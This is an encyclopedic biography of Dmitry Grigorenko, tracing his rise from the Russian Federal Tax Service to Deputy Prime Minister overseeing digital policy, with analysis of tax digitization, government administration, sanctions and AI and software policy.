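# Dmitry Grigorenko: from the Federal Tax Service to Deputy Prime Minister for digital policy

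## Education and career in the tax service, to January 2020

Dmitry Yuryevich Grigorenko (born 14 July 1978) is a Russian official who was a Deputy Prime Minister, a cabinet member who coordinates a group of ministries and agencies for the Prime Minister, from 21 January 2020 to 22 October 2026. Throughout that time he was also Chief of the Government Staff, which prepares the cabinet's decisions and checks that ministries carry them out. He oversaw digital policy, including artificial intelligence, from May 2024. On the day he left office, the state-controlled bank Sberbank announced his nomination as deputy chairman of its executive board, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Экс-вице-премьера Дмитрия Григоренко выдвинули на пост зампреда правления "Сбера"* (2026).

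Grigorenko's whole career before 2020 was in tax administration. He comes from Nizhnevartovsk, in the Tyumen region of western Siberia, and studied in Krasnodar region in the south. Interfax's *State Duma approves Grigorenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024) lists two institutions, the Institute of Economy, Law and Natural Sciences at Kuban State University and the Kuban Institute of International Enterprise and Management, and gives 2000 as the year he graduated. Profiles differ on whether he studied finance or law, but both could be right because he has two diplomas. Some give finance, while *Чем известен Дмитрий Григоренко* (2020), a profile in the Moscow business daily Kommersant, gives law for the university degree.

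The same profile has the fullest list of his tax posts. In the table, "section" means a unit inside a department or directorate, and "profit tax" means the Russian tax on company profits.

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| October 2000 to 2003 | First-category specialist, tax inspectorate No. 4, Krasnodar |
| 2003 | Chief state tax inspector, interregional inspectorate No. 2 for the largest taxpayers |
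| 2003 to 2006 | At the head office, on profit tax: chief state tax inspector in an analysis section, then deputy head of the analysis section, then head of the section for taxing commercial organizations |
| From 2006 | Head of the section administering profit tax for commercial organizations |
| Until 2012 | Head of the section for profit tax and special tax regimes |
| 2012 to 2013 | Head of the taxation directorate |
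| August 2013 | Head of the directorate for taxing legal entities |
| 4 October 2013 to January 2020 | Deputy head of the Federal Tax Service |

The biographies disagree on several details, mostly early ones. Some accounts say he started as an inspector, but a first-category specialist is more junior, and Kommersant's list gives him the title of inspector only in 2003. That list also says he was "performing the duties" of chief inspector at the large-taxpayer office, which in Russian usually means an acting appointment. Kommersant's *Уходящие вице-премьеры* (2026), published as he was leaving the government, says instead that he became chief inspector there, in the section that audited companies at their own premises. The 2026 article also uses agency names more precisely. The Federal Tax Service, Russia's national tax authority, dates only from 2004, and the Krasnodar inspectorate he joined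 belonged to its predecessor, the Ministry of Taxes and Levies. Other profiles put the 2006 promotion in 2008. These differences don't change the general picture of about three years in a regional office followed by ten working on company taxation in Moscow.

His last section covered special tax regimes, under which small firms, farmers and sole traders pay one simplified charge in place of several ordinary taxes. This specialist work was not closely related to the information systems that later made the service famous.

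### Working under Mishustin

Mikhail Mishustin headed the Federal Tax Service from April 2010 until he became Prime Minister in January 2020. He had been a deputy tax minister until 2004, so he briefly overlapped at the ministry with Grigorenko, who was a newly arrived inspector. Nothing in the biographies suggests that they worked together then.

Grigorenko already worked at the Federal Tax Service when Mishustin arrived, so he was not someone Mishustin brought with him. By contrast, Alexey Overchuk, another of Mishustin's deputies at the service, had followed Mishustin from job to job, or at least moved alongside him. According to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *Alexey Overchuk*, Overchuk was deputy head of the federal real estate cadaster agency from 2004 and of the agency for special economic zones in 2007 and 2008. He then worked at the investment group UFG Asset Management until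 2010, when he became an adviser to the head of the Federal Tax Service. Mishustin ran both agencies and then worked at UFG over nearly the same years.

Mishustin quickly promoted Grigorenko, who had spent most of a decade as a deputy head or head of sections. Between 2012 and October 2013 Grigorenko took charge of one directorate, then another, and after about two months in the second he became a deputy head of the whole service, at 35. He held that post for a little over six years, longer than any other tax job.

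### What the service digitized

The service's best-known system concerns value-added tax (VAT). A firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it has paid on its purchases, and pays the state the difference. The subtraction is the weak point, because a buyer can claim back tax that the seller never paid to the state. Inspectors who look at one return at a time may find the buyer's papers in order.

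To solve this, the tax service began collecting records of every deal from both the buyer and the seller. From 2015 firms had to file the details of individual invoices with their VAT returns. Software then checks whether each of the buyer's invoices appears among the sales that the seller declared. The Federal Tax Service of Russia's *Advanced technological systems and digital services for tax administration* (2025) describes the current version as a risk-management tool that automatically compares the invoice data and finds discrepancies.

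Suppose a wholesaler buys goods on an invoice of 1,200,000 roubles. At a rate of 20 percent, that is 1,000,000 for the goods and 200,000 of VAT. The wholesaler sells them on to a shop for 1,800,000 roubles, of which 300,000 is VAT, and files a return:

- VAT charged on the sale: 300,000 roubles
- VAT claimed back on the purchase: 200,000 roubles
- VAT to pay: 100,000 roubles

This is correct as long as the supplier declares its own sale and accounts for the other 200,000. If it does not, the state has given credit for 200,000 roubles it never received. The system searches the supplier's return for the matching invoice, finds nothing, and flags a gap of 200,000 roubles between the two named firms. An inspector then knows which transaction to ask about, though the flag does not prove fraud, since the supplier may have mistyped a number or filed late.

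A more careful fraudster would have the supplier declare the sale and then cancel the tax with a purchase from a third firm that files nothing and soon disappears. The wholesaler's and supplier's records now match, and the gap is between the supplier and the third firm, so the software has to follow chains of firms as well as pairs. The Eurasian Economic Commission's *ASK-NDS 2*, an entry on the system under its Russian name, describes it as a tool against illegal VAT refunds that locates the gap within a chain of trading partners.

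Matching works because a business that wants its deduction has a reason to report the invoice. Shoppers claim no deduction, so online cash registers cover retail sales instead. After a pilot, the service began in 2017 to require retailers to use registers that send it data on each sale. According to a *Foreign Policy* passage reproduced in VATupdate's *how russia shrank the vat gap from 20 to less than 1* (2020), the data arrive in under 90 seconds, even from Siberia. They include each item on a receipt, so officials can compare a shop's takings with what it declares. The system still misses sales that cashiers never ring up. According to the same passage, the service also applied artificial intelligence to the transaction data to identify likely evaders, though the basic comparison of two invoices doesn't require it.

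Many self-employed people, such as tutors, drivers and cleaners, had neither invoices nor a till. In January 2019 the government began piloting a "professional income tax" for them in four regions, paid through a mobile app. The user enters a payment, and the app issues an electronic receipt to the customer, reports the income and calculates the tax. It can also take the tax from a linked bank card. According to the Federal Tax Service of Russia, users file no returns and need no cash register.

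The law set the rate at 4 percent on income from private individuals and 6 percent on income from companies and registered entrepreneurs. A tutor who earned 40,000 roubles in a month from families and 10,000 from a language school would owe 1,600 plus 600, or 2,200 roubles. Ordinary personal income tax, then 13 percent, would have come to 6,500. New users also received a credit of 10,000 roubles, which cut the two rates to 3 and 4 percent until it ran out, so the tutor's first bill would have been 1,600 roubles. The rate was deliberately low because no system could detect a tutor who didn't register, so registering had to be more attractive than hiding and worrying about it.

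### What the figures show

According to the VATupdate passage, the share of VAT that went uncollected fell from around 20 percent to less than 1 percent under Mishustin, compared with about 10 percent in the United Kingdom. These figures may not be comparable. A VAT gap usually measures receipts against all the tax that would come in if everybody paid, so it must include an estimate for undeclared sales. Invoice matching cannot detect a sale that both buyer and seller keep off the books, because neither return mentions it. A figure below 1 percent is plausible as the share of claimed deductions with no matching sale, but it would be astonishing as a measure of all evasion in a large economy. The passage does not explain how the figure was calculated, so it is unclear which of the two was measured.

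Revenue figures are firmer, but revenue grew for several reasons. Tabakh (2020), in *Enter Mishustin*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that tax revenues grew by an average of 17 percent a year in real terms from 2017 to 2019. Over Mishustin's whole tenure, real VAT revenues rose by an average of 5.5 percent a year and personal income tax by 2 percent. These averages cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. Still, if VAT was the tax the new systems protected best, the much faster growth of total revenue suggests that it had other causes too. Oil may be one, because the service also collects the extraction tax on it and oil prices recovered after 2016.

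The other causes are easier to see in 2019, when nominal VAT revenues rose 17 percent. Tabakh attributes part of this rise to slightly higher inflation and to the increase in the standard rate from 18 to 20 percent. The rate increase alone raises the tax on the same sales by about 11 percent. If all sales had been taxed at the standard rate, inflation, growth in trade and better collection would together account for only about 5 percent. Some goods are taxed at a lower rate, so the actual figure is probably somewhat higher, but the software clearly cannot be credited with the whole 17 percent.

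For the years before the rate increase, Tabakh credits technology, better administration and the full use of civil and criminal law. He also thinks the image of an all-knowing tax officer did more for compliance than prosecutions did. If he is right, businesses complied partly because of what they believed the systems could detect, and that effect is very hard to separate from the effect of what the systems actually caught.

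The personal income tax figure is modest but in some ways more persuasive. The rate stayed flat, and from 2014 earnings rose more slowly than prices, yet real receipts rose on average over the period. More complete reporting of wages would produce that pattern. But the average includes years before 2014, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Success had a cost as well. Tabakh argues that heavier collection helped to slow economic growth, and reports Mishustin's own admission that it was not ideal for tax revenues to grow thirty-three times faster than GDP. (A ratio that size has as much to do with how little GDP was growing.)

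### How much of the reform was Grigorenko's

Profiles of Grigorenko often credit him with this reform in general terms. In October 2026, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, said he had been responsible for large-scale projects to modernize the service and for building the key processes of tax administration. A reader could easily take that to mean invoice matching and online cash registers.

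Kommersant lists the directorates Grigorenko coordinated as deputy head of the Federal Tax Service as those for tax debt, taxpayer registration, the modernization of the tax authorities, and personal income tax together with social insurance contributions. The list does not include VAT, audits or cash registers.

Daniil Yegorov, a deputy head from 2011, was responsible for those. The Federal Tax Service of Russia's *Daniil Egorov* lists him as in charge of desk and field audits, transfer pricing (the prices that related companies charge one another) and real-time monitoring. It also lists him as responsible for developing and introducing the three systems described above, VAT cross-matching, online cash registers and the app for the self-employed.

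The way the service divides its work supports this biography, though the biography can be expected to be somewhat generous to Yegorov, who now runs the service that published it. When officials presented their systems to foreign visitors in August 2025, the head of the desk audit directorate explained the VAT platform and the head of the operative control directorate explained the cash registers. Both subjects fall within the areas Yegorov supervised as a deputy, and neither matches anything on Grigorenko's list.

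The question remains partly open for two reasons. First, Kommersant does not specify what the directorate for modernizing the tax authorities did. It might have reorganized offices and procedures, or it might have worked on the computer systems that everyone else's projects ran on, in which case the profiles have some basis for giving Grigorenko general credit. Second, it would be odd if he had played no part in the tax on the self-employed. In law it is a special tax regime, the kind of tax his section handled before 2012, and for its users it replaces personal income tax, which he supervised in 2019. However, the only explicit attribution is to Yegorov, and the profiles quote no statement by Grigorenko from those years showing how he saw his own role.

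His directorates did affect how well the systems worked. Matching depends on knowing who each firm is, and a shell company has to get through registration before it can issue a false invoice. The 200,000 roubles in the example reach the budget only if somebody collects them, and debt was his area. The service now has a system that builds a digital profile of each debtor and models whether restructuring or bankruptcy would return more to creditors, but its published description does not date the system to his time. He also introduced a new tax system in Crimea after Russia annexed it in 2014, work that British sanctions later cited, according to a copy of the sanctions entry kept by the Latvian data company Lursoft.

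Mishustin led the tax reform and Yegorov was in charge of its three best-known systems, so it is inaccurate to call Grigorenko its author. Grigorenko specialised in company taxation and became one of several deputies, responsible for the parts of the service that registered taxpayers, collected debts and administered the taxes on wages.

The appointments of January 2020 fit that division. Mishustin became Prime Minister on 16 January, and the next day Yegorov took over the Federal Tax Service, including the systems he had overseen. On 21 January Overchuk and Grigorenko both became Deputy Prime Ministers. Mishustin chose Grigorenko, the one who had made his career inside the tax administration, to run the Government Staff.

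## Deputy Prime Minister and Chief of the Government Staff, 2020 to 2024

Dmitry Medvedev, Prime Minister since 2012, resigned with his whole cabinet on 15 January 2020, the day of President Putin's annual speech to parliament (Dyner, *Reconstruction of the Russian Government*). Six days later, Putin signed the decree naming Mishustin's ministers. Medvedev's cabinet had taken almost two months to form in 2018, and OSW's *Russia's new government* (2020) treats the speed of this change as proof that it was prepared in advance. Only three deputy prime ministers kept their posts, and almost half of the ministers were new.

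Burkhardt argues in *Foolproofing Putinism* that Medvedev had increasingly come to look like a hindrance to reforming the state administration. This is one explanation for the change, and it bears directly on Grigorenko's job. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, predicted on 16 January that Mishustin would start by reforming the administration.

Grigorenko replaced Konstantin Chuychenko, who had studied law with Medvedev and became justice minister, according to Meduza's *Half of Russia's executive cabinet has been replaced* (2020). The Bell's *Who's who in the new Russian government* notes that several of Mishustin's deputies from the Federal Tax Service joined him in government, and takes this as a sign that Putin had let him bring in some of his own people. On 22 January Mishustin appointed new department heads in the Government Staff, but the state news agency TASS reported that the two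 in charge of the defense industry and defense orders stayed. The former head of international cooperation became one of Grigorenko's deputies.

### From a ministry's draft to a signature

Government Resolution 260, adopted in 2004 and amended many times since, sets out how the Government Staff works. Its departments each cover a policy area, and its secretariats serve the Prime Minister, the deputy prime ministers and the Chief. Suppose the Ministry of Agriculture wants to change which farmers qualify for a machinery subsidy:

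1. The ministry writes a draft resolution, consults the other ministries concerned, such as Finance, and submits the papers to the government.
2. The Staff department for agriculture checks them. If the ministry has broken the rules on submitting drafts, the department can send everything back.
3. The department can ask other agencies for more information and bring in outside specialists. Its director then initials the draft and signs an expert opinion on it.
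4. If the Ministry of Finance still objects to the cost, the Deputy Prime Minister for agriculture can call a meeting. That official's secretariat organizes it and writes up the decision with the department's help.
5. The Prime Minister's secretariat sees that the finished draft reaches him on time, and he signs it. If the full cabinet has to discuss it first, the Staff prepares the papers for that as well.
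6. After the signature, the Staff checks whether the ministry carries the decision out.

The Chief does not sign the resolution, and another Deputy Prime Minister is responsible for farm subsidies. But all department directors in the Staff answer to the Chief, even though the cabinet formally appoints and dismisses them. Directors also send the Chief their proposals for hiring, rewarding and disciplining staff.

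This gives the Chief influence over almost every subject the cabinet deals with. A critical expert opinion or a request for more figures can delay a proposal without anyone openly opposing it, so ministers who want a quick decision have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Chief. The Chief also learns which ministries are late in doing what they promised. Morozov (2025) counts the post among "the most powerful back-office jobs" held by the Kremlin official Dmitry Kozak. But its power depends largely on the Prime Minister's confidence, and a Chief who lost that would still have the departments but could do much less with them.

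Burkhardt, writing in early 2021, reports that the office grew to 1,792 staff under Grigorenko and adopted a new structure that mirrored the cabinet's. Until then, much of the Staff's effort had gone into servicing 61 government commissions. The new structure was meant to let it work on policy and settle disputes between ministries.

### The first portfolio

Mishustin divided the policy areas among his deputies in late January 2020. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russian PM Mishustin and Finance Minister Siluanov move to curb powers*, Grigorenko's portfolio covered fulfilment of the national projects, trade policy and alcohol sales. The national projects were Putin's main spending program, worth about $420 billion according to The Bell, and covered areas ranging from roads to culture. First Deputy Prime Minister Andrei Belousov managed them, so Grigorenko's role was apparently to check that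 ministries carried them out. bne IntelliNews' *Who's who in the new Russian government* also lists foreign trade among Belousov's duties, which suggests that Grigorenko handled domestic trade.

Surprisingly, Grigorenko did not oversee tax, although he was the only Deputy Prime Minister who had spent twenty years working on it. The first of these articles describes him as losing control of the budget and taxation, which is odd wording because he had been in office for only about a week. Under an agreement of 29 January, Finance Minister Anton Siluanov reported directly to Mishustin instead of to a Deputy Prime Minister. The second list still puts finance under Belousov, not Grigorenko, but the account of the agreement is more detailed and explains why the ministry was an exception.

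Dmitry Chernyshenko, a former chairman of the media company Gazprom Media, was responsible for digital policy, along with innovation, media, culture, tourism and sport. Grigorenko took over digital policy only in May 2024. Until then, his Staff processed drafts on digital subjects as it did all others.

Chernyshenko also took on some work that might have been expected to go to the Government Staff, where the earlier project office had been a department. On 22 February 2021 the government created a Coordination Center under him to deal with urgent failures and priority tasks that cut across ministries. Its decisions were binding on all federal executive bodies. A predecessor task force had dealt with unpaid bonuses for doctors treating Covid-19 patients, hot meals for schoolchildren and shortages of certain drugs. Burkhardt expected the new center to become the government's main troubleshooter,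 so Grigorenko's control over routine business did not extend to every emergency.

### Cuts in the civil service

Grigorenko coordinated the largest administrative change of these years, a cut in civil service posts. The plan was to remove about 32,000 posts from the federal executive, up to 5 percent in central offices and up to 10 percent in the regions. Burkhardt compares the scope of the wider reform only with that of the 2003 and 2004 reform, which created the system of ministries, services and agencies that Russia still uses.

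Most of the posts cut were vacant, so their number overstates the effect on employees. A regional office with 100 posts and 90 employees, for example, can cut 10 percent of its posts without dismissing anyone. The budget includes a salary for each vacant post, and a manager may spend that money on discretionary bonuses. Cutting the post can therefore make pay more transparent if the money goes into regular salaries instead, but it doesn't by itself reduce paperwork or speed up decisions.

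Meanwhile the Government Staff was expanding. That is defensible if better coordination at the center saves work elsewhere, but awkward for a reform presented as reducing bureaucracy. The government also reorganized some 40 development institutions, the state bodies that finance or promote investment and technology. It planned to close six and align the others' work with national goals, while cutting staff, salaries and privileges.

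Burkhardt's assessment is favorable but early, and he left open whether the reform would turn out to be yet another restructuring of the executive. He treats the whole reform as Mishustin's. As with the tax systems, Grigorenko does not deserve credit for the design, though his office had to put much of it into practice.

### Fewer inspections

Grigorenko also oversaw the reform of state inspections, in which fire, sanitary, labor and other inspectors visit businesses. The tax service had set a precedent by inspecting fewer firms. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that on-site tax inspections fell by 30 percent in 2018, when only 0.18 percent of companies and entrepreneurs had one, while revenue kept growing. Inspectors could leave most firms alone because they used data to choose which ones to inspect.

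Putin signed the law on state control on 31 July 2020, and most of it took effect on 1 July 2021. It applied a similar idea to other inspectorates, requiring them to sort the sites they supervise by risk, meaning how likely a violation is and how much harm it could do. The operator of a refinery in the highest category can expect a scheduled inspection every year, while a small clothes shop in the lowest has none. A complaint about a serious danger can still lead to an unscheduled inspection of the shop. The law also puts more weight on warnings and advisory visits.

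The comparison with tax is limited, because tax officials receive invoices and sales records from every firm, whether or not they visit it, while fire inspectors receive no such data about blocked exits. If inspectors stop visiting sites they have rated low-risk, they lose their best way of finding out that a rating was wrong.

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government suspended most scheduled inspections for the rest of the year to relieve businesses under sanctions. It still allowed them at some especially dangerous sites. Unscheduled inspections generally needed a serious reason, such as a threat to life or health, and often a prosecutor's consent. The government later extended these limits.

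Officials pointed to the falling number of inspections as the main result. This benefited businesses, since inspections take up time and can be an opportunity for extortion. But the drop is weak evidence that the 2020 law worked, because the number would have fallen sharply from March 2022 even if the risk ratings had been worthless. It also doesn't show whether shops, factories and schools became safer. A better test would compare accidents, poisonings and fires at sites that inspectors stopped visiting with those at similar sites they still visited.

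### Electronic paperwork

Moving government paperwork to electronic systems was closer to the Chief's everyday work. Under Resolution 260, the Staff is responsible for its own document flow and archive, and the Chief approves its instruction on handling documents. In the subsidy example, an electronic file lets several departments read the draft at the same time. It can also record who has had the draft and for how long, which makes delays harder to hide.

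That helps with speed, but it can't make the figures in the file accurate. Burkhardt describes more than 800 information systems within the executive, few of them compatible, and says officials often manipulate the data they enter. The government approved a national data management system in 2019, but its regional trials ran into trouble where agencies had overlapping functions. Burkhardt's criticism concerns state databases in general rather than the Staff's document system, but the Staff still depends on what ministries send it.

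### The VTB supervisory board

In September 2020 Grigorenko became chairman of the supervisory board of VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, in which the state holds a controlling stake. The supervisory board oversees the bank's management on behalf of its shareholders. The executive board, under Andrei Kostin, continued to run the bank day to day.

Grigorenko had never worked in a bank. He took over as chair from Siluanov, the finance minister, so the post seems to have depended on government rank rather than banking experience. Having a Deputy Prime Minister as chair gives the state a direct say over a lender it controls. The drawback is that the same person oversees the bank and helps prepare government decisions that may affect its profits.

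Sources differ on his other board seats. The British sanctions list also names him as chairman at VEB.RF, the state development corporation, whereas the Swiss and Australian lists mention only VTB. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, puts him on the board of DOM.RF, a state housing finance company, in an entry reproduced by the OpenSanctions database.

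### The sanctions of 2022

The European Union added Grigorenko to its sanctions list on 23 February 2022, the day before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, under Council Decision 2022/265. The Swiss entry, which follows the EU's reasoning, lists his government posts and his chairmanship of VTB. According to the entry, he was responsible at the tax service for setting up new local tax legislation for Crimea after Russia annexed it in 2014. On this basis, the entry describes him as responsible for policies that undermine Ukraine's territorial integrity. It also states that he gave financial and material support to, and benefited from, the Russian decision-makers behind the annexation or the destabilization of eastern Ukraine.

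The United Kingdom followed on 15 March with an asset freeze and a travel ban. OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022), from the British office that implements financial sanctions, added 350 entries that day, and his entry doesn't describe his conduct. Ministers used an urgent procedure that let them rely on another government's listing, in this case the EU's. Such a listing lapses after 56 days unless ministers extend it or establish their own grounds, so they had until 10 May to do either. The history in Lursoft's copy shows that an earlier version of the entry was last in force on 9 May, so the fuller British statement probably dates from about then.

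The first of that statement's two claims is that, as deputy head of the tax service, he "introduced and implemented a new tax system in Crimea". This is plausible, because he had been a deputy head since October 2013 and Russian tax law replaced Ukrainian law in Crimea from the start of 2015. The change meant registering local firms and residents with the Russian service. The British wording also fits his post better than the EU's, since a tax service applies legislation but does not pass it. However, neither text describes specific orders or decisions he made, so they do not show how much of the work he did himself.

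The second claim is that as Chief of the Government Staff he had "overseen" Putin's decision to sign the decrees recognizing the Donetsk and Luhansk republics, the Russian-backed entities in eastern Ukraine. This is much harder to accept as worded, because the Government Staff serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet, and its Chief has no authority over the president's decisions. The claim may mean that he helped carry out the decision, but it includes no details. Britain later barred him from receiving trust services, on 21 March 2023, and from acting as a company director, on 9 April 2025.

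The United States sanctioned Grigorenko on 2 June 2022. Some secondary accounts say May, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Severs More Networks Providing Support for Putin and Russia's Elites* (2022) confirms the June date. The Treasury used Executive Order 14024, which allows sanctions on anyone who is or has been a leader or senior official of the Russian government. Holding office was enough, and his entry mentions neither Crimea nor VTB. The sanctions blocked any property he had in the United States and any company in which he and other blocked persons together owned at least half, and barred Americans from dealing with either without a license or exemption. Australia, Canada and New Zealand had already sanctioned him.

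## The digital policy portfolio from May 2024

On 13 May 2024 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved Grigorenko for a second term as Deputy Prime Minister. Putin had just begun a new presidential term, which in Russia requires a new cabinet, although much of the old one stayed, according to The Moscow Times' *Reshuffle 2024* (2024). Interfax reported that Grigorenko would keep finance, supervision (the state's inspectors) and the Government Staff, and add digital development, communications and competition policy. Finance was not in his January 2020 portfolio, so he must have taken it on between then and May 2024.

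Grigorenko took over the digital portfolio from Chernyshenko. Boris Belyakov, Mishustin's press secretary, explained the change in a statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced in English. He said that the IT industry had grown fast under Chernyshenko and that the next job was to put the new platforms to use, for which Grigorenko had "extensive experience in implementing key IT systems". That description of his experience is somewhat generous, because Yegorov ran the best-known systems at the tax service. But Grigorenko had by then spent four years moving the government's own paperwork onto computers.

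Mishustin settled the details on 20 May. Chernyshenko kept support for AI research, the training of AI specialists, universities and the mass media, according to Interfax's *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies* (2024). The article also lists "communications" among Chernyshenko's duties, but limits his share of the Ministry of Digital Development to mass communications and the media, so telecoms presumably went to Grigorenko. Grigorenko was at first responsible for the use of AI in government and industry, but not for AI research. His formal role in AI grew in March 2026, when Mishustin appointed him to head a government AI subcommittee, according to the law firm KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee*.

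Grigorenko shared responsibility for competition policy with another Deputy Prime Minister, Alexander Novak. Interfax's *Novak to take charge of economic development, investment policy and countersanctions* (2024) lists competition policy among Novak's duties, along with coordinating the Federal Antimonopoly Service "within the set area of activity". Grigorenko directed part of the agency's work too. In June 2024 he met its leaders and set their medium-term tasks, including simplifying auctions of state property, according to the Federal Antimonopoly Service (2024). That month he also replaced Belousov as deputy chairman of the commission that vets foreign investment, according to Interfax's *Grigorenko replaces Belousov as deputy chairman of government commission on foreign investment* (2024).

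### Grigorenko and Shadayev

Maksut Shadayev, Minister of Digital Development since January 2020, kept his post. His ministry wrote the draft laws, managed the budget for digital programs and dealt with companies day to day. Grigorenko could give the ministry instructions but could not sign its orders, and Shadayev still answered to Chernyshenko on media matters.

Grigorenko had an advantage over Chernyshenko because, as Chief of the Government Staff, he ran the office that examined the digital proposals he sponsored. This probably made decisions faster, but it also weakened scrutiny, since a department director who found fault with a digital draft was criticizing the boss's project.

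The arrangement makes it hard to separate Grigorenko's work from Shadayev's. Officials usually presented measures as the government's or the ministry's, and Grigorenko announced many that Shadayev's staff had written.

### The Data Economy project

The largest program in the portfolio was the Data Economy national project, which began in January 2025 and runs to 2030. It replaced the Digital Economy program of 2019 to 2024. Grigorenko supervised the new project and Shadayev managed it. Its nine parts cover internet access, digital platforms for social services, AI, digital government, Russian software, applied research, cybersecurity, training and official statistics. In February 2024 Putin promised at least 700 billion roubles for the project over six years.

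Putin's decree of 7 May 2024 on national goals set the main targets, before Grigorenko took over the portfolio:

| Area | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Internet access | Fast broadband available to 97 percent of households |
| Public services | 99 percent of the most widely used services provided electronically |
| Software | At least 80 percent of organizations in key industries using Russian software for their main processes |
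| Investment | Spending on Russian IT products growing twice as fast as GDP |

The target for public services is stricter than the previous one. A 2024 program document published by Rosstat, the state statistics service, still uses the earlier target of 95 percent of services available online. A service can count as available online even if people who apply on a website then have to take their papers to an office.

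The software target is easier to meet officially than in practice. A factory might use Russian programs for its accounts and email but still design its products with an old foreign one. Whether the factory meets the target depends on which processes officials treat as "main".

In 2019 the Accounts Chamber, which audits the federal budget, criticized the earlier Digital Economy program for spending its funds too slowly. The new project relied on the same ministry. In May 2026 Mishustin promoted Svetlana Karetskaya, who had overseen how the ministry allocated and spent money on both programs, to deputy minister responsible for supporting the project (Interfax's *Russian Digital Ministry department head Karetskaya promoted to deputy minister* (2026)). The project was less than two years old when Grigorenko left office, too early to judge it against targets for 2030.

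### Online services and shared systems

Russians deal with the state online mainly through Gosuslugi, a portal with more than 100 million accounts by the ministry's count. Grigorenko's main idea for it was the "life situation", which groups services by event instead of by agency. After a birth, for example, parents need a birth certificate, an insurance number for the child and perhaps several benefits, each from a different office. The portal gathers these into one sequence and reuses data the agencies already hold.

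In September 2026 Grigorenko told Vesti (2026), the state broadcaster's news site, that one life situation combined 15 to 17 services, and that AI would adjust it to the individual. Asked whether the portal would soon guess people's thoughts, he said, "Yes, we are heading there." This would be an improvement for a parent who doesn't know which benefits exist.

However, the portal holds so much personal data that it can also be used for purposes people don't welcome. A law of April 2023 lets military offices send conscription notices through it, and a notice takes legal effect seven days after it appears in the official register, whether or not the person has read it. Some users tried to delete their accounts when the law passed, and this distrust remained when Grigorenko took over digital policy.

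The portal relies on the hundreds of separate state databases that Burkhardt criticized. The government responded with Gostech, a shared platform on which agencies build their systems from common parts, such as identity checks and data storage. A region that needs a register of school places can assemble one there instead of paying a contractor to build it from scratch. Gostech grew out of an experiment with Sberbank's technology that began in 2020. Its drawback is that many agencies come to depend on one platform and on the companies that maintain it.

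Grigorenko wanted to spread AI in the same way. In April 2025 he took part in a meeting where a State Council commission of regional and federal officials agreed on a platform of standard AI tools for the regions. According to the industry association Digital Economy (2025), the plan was to adapt the best tools already used in individual regions, in areas such as health care and utilities, for the whole country.

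Progress seems to have been slow. Eighteen months later, on 6 October 2026, Mishustin was still saying the government had to arrange such access. Vesti reported him as saying that federal, regional and municipal bodies should get ready-made Russian AI services through Gostech without building their own computing capacity or finding extra money. Vesti's headline mistakenly names Goskluch, an app for electronic signatures, but CNews (2026), a technology news site, also names Gostech.

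### Replacing foreign software

Most of the rules on foreign software predated Grigorenko's portfolio. The ministry has kept a register of Russian software since 2016, and state buyers must normally choose from it. After Western suppliers began to leave in 2022, Putin banned state bodies and many state companies from using foreign software at the most important sites of "critical information infrastructure", effective 1 January 2025. The term covers computer systems in fields such as energy, banking, transport and health, where a failure could do serious harm.

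The main change under Grigorenko was an April 2025 law, in force from September, that extended to private owners the obligation to move significant systems to registered software. A private bank, for example, must identify which of its systems count as significant and move them by the dates the government sets.

The security argument is reasonable, because a foreign supplier that has left Russia may no longer fix flaws in its product and could in principle switch it off. But data can be lost when a working system is replaced, and the new product may fail under load. Industrial companies objected to the cost and the deadlines, and pointed out that Russian programs for engineering design and production control were less mature than the foreign ones. Guaranteed demand gives developers money to improve their products but less reason to do so, because their customers can't go back to the foreign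 supplier.

In May 2026 Grigorenko argued that Russian software needed built-in industrial AI, according to a headline on Vesti. That goes further than replacing existing products, and it would make the task harder for companies that had not yet caught up with the ones they were copying.

### Taxing the IT industry

Grigorenko oversaw finance as well as digital development, so he was responsible both for raising revenue and for an industry that wanted lower taxes. Accredited IT companies that earned at least 70 percent of their income from IT paid no federal or regional profit tax from 2022 to 2024. Their rate rose to 5 percent in 2025, against a standard 25 percent, and their social insurance contributions rose from 7.6 to 15 percent of most wages in 2026.

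Take a software company with a profit of 100 million roubles and a payroll of 200 million, where nobody earns enough to reach the ceiling for contributions:

| Year | Profit tax | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 15.2 million | 15.2 million |
| 2025 | 5 million | 15.2 million | 20.2 million |
| 2026 | 5 million | 30 million | 35 million |
| 2026, at standard rates | 25 million | 60 million | 85 million |

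The company's bill more than doubled in two years, though it still paid well under half the standard amount. In September 2025 the Ministry of Finance also proposed ending the VAT exemption for sales of registered Russian software. Software associations objected that customers would pay more just as the state was pressing them to switch to Russian products, and the government dropped the proposal. It kept the higher contributions, which most affect companies whose main cost is programmers.

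Other support included deferral of military service for IT workers and cheap mortgages for those outside Moscow and St Petersburg. By August 2026 the government was planning to simplify paperwork for AI developers and give them better terms for renting data centers, according to Izvestia's *Промпт перемен* (2026).

### Telephone and online fraud

The Bank of Russia reported that fraudsters stole 27.5 billion roubles from bank customers in 2024, about three-quarters more than the year before. Many of them phone people and pretend to be bank staff, police or officials. Grigorenko presented the government's response, a package of about 30 measures that became law on 1 April 2025 and took effect in stages.

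An example of attempted fraud makes the measures easier to follow. A caller tells a pensioner that her savings are in danger and asks her to read out a login code, then withdraw the money and hand it to a courier.

1. If the call comes from a company, her phone should show the company's name. A supposed bank call without one is suspicious.
2. Her operator holds back a text message with a login code for Gosuslugi while she is on the phone, so she can't read it out.
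3. If she goes to a cash machine, the bank checks for signs of fraud, such as an unusual sum or time of day. It can limit her to 50,000 roubles a day for 48 hours.
4. Banks, telecom operators and online platforms pass details of suspicious numbers and accounts to a shared state system, so that one company's warning can reach the others.

The law also bars banks, operators and state bodies from contacting customers through foreign messaging apps, so people can treat any such message as false. In August 2025 the ministry published a second package that proposed limiting the number of bank cards per person and making banks and operators compensate some victims.

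The delays are probably the most useful part, because this kind of fraud depends on keeping the victim frightened and in a hurry. Labels are less useful because they help only if people notice when one is missing. Companies that phone their customers also complained about what operators charged for the labels.

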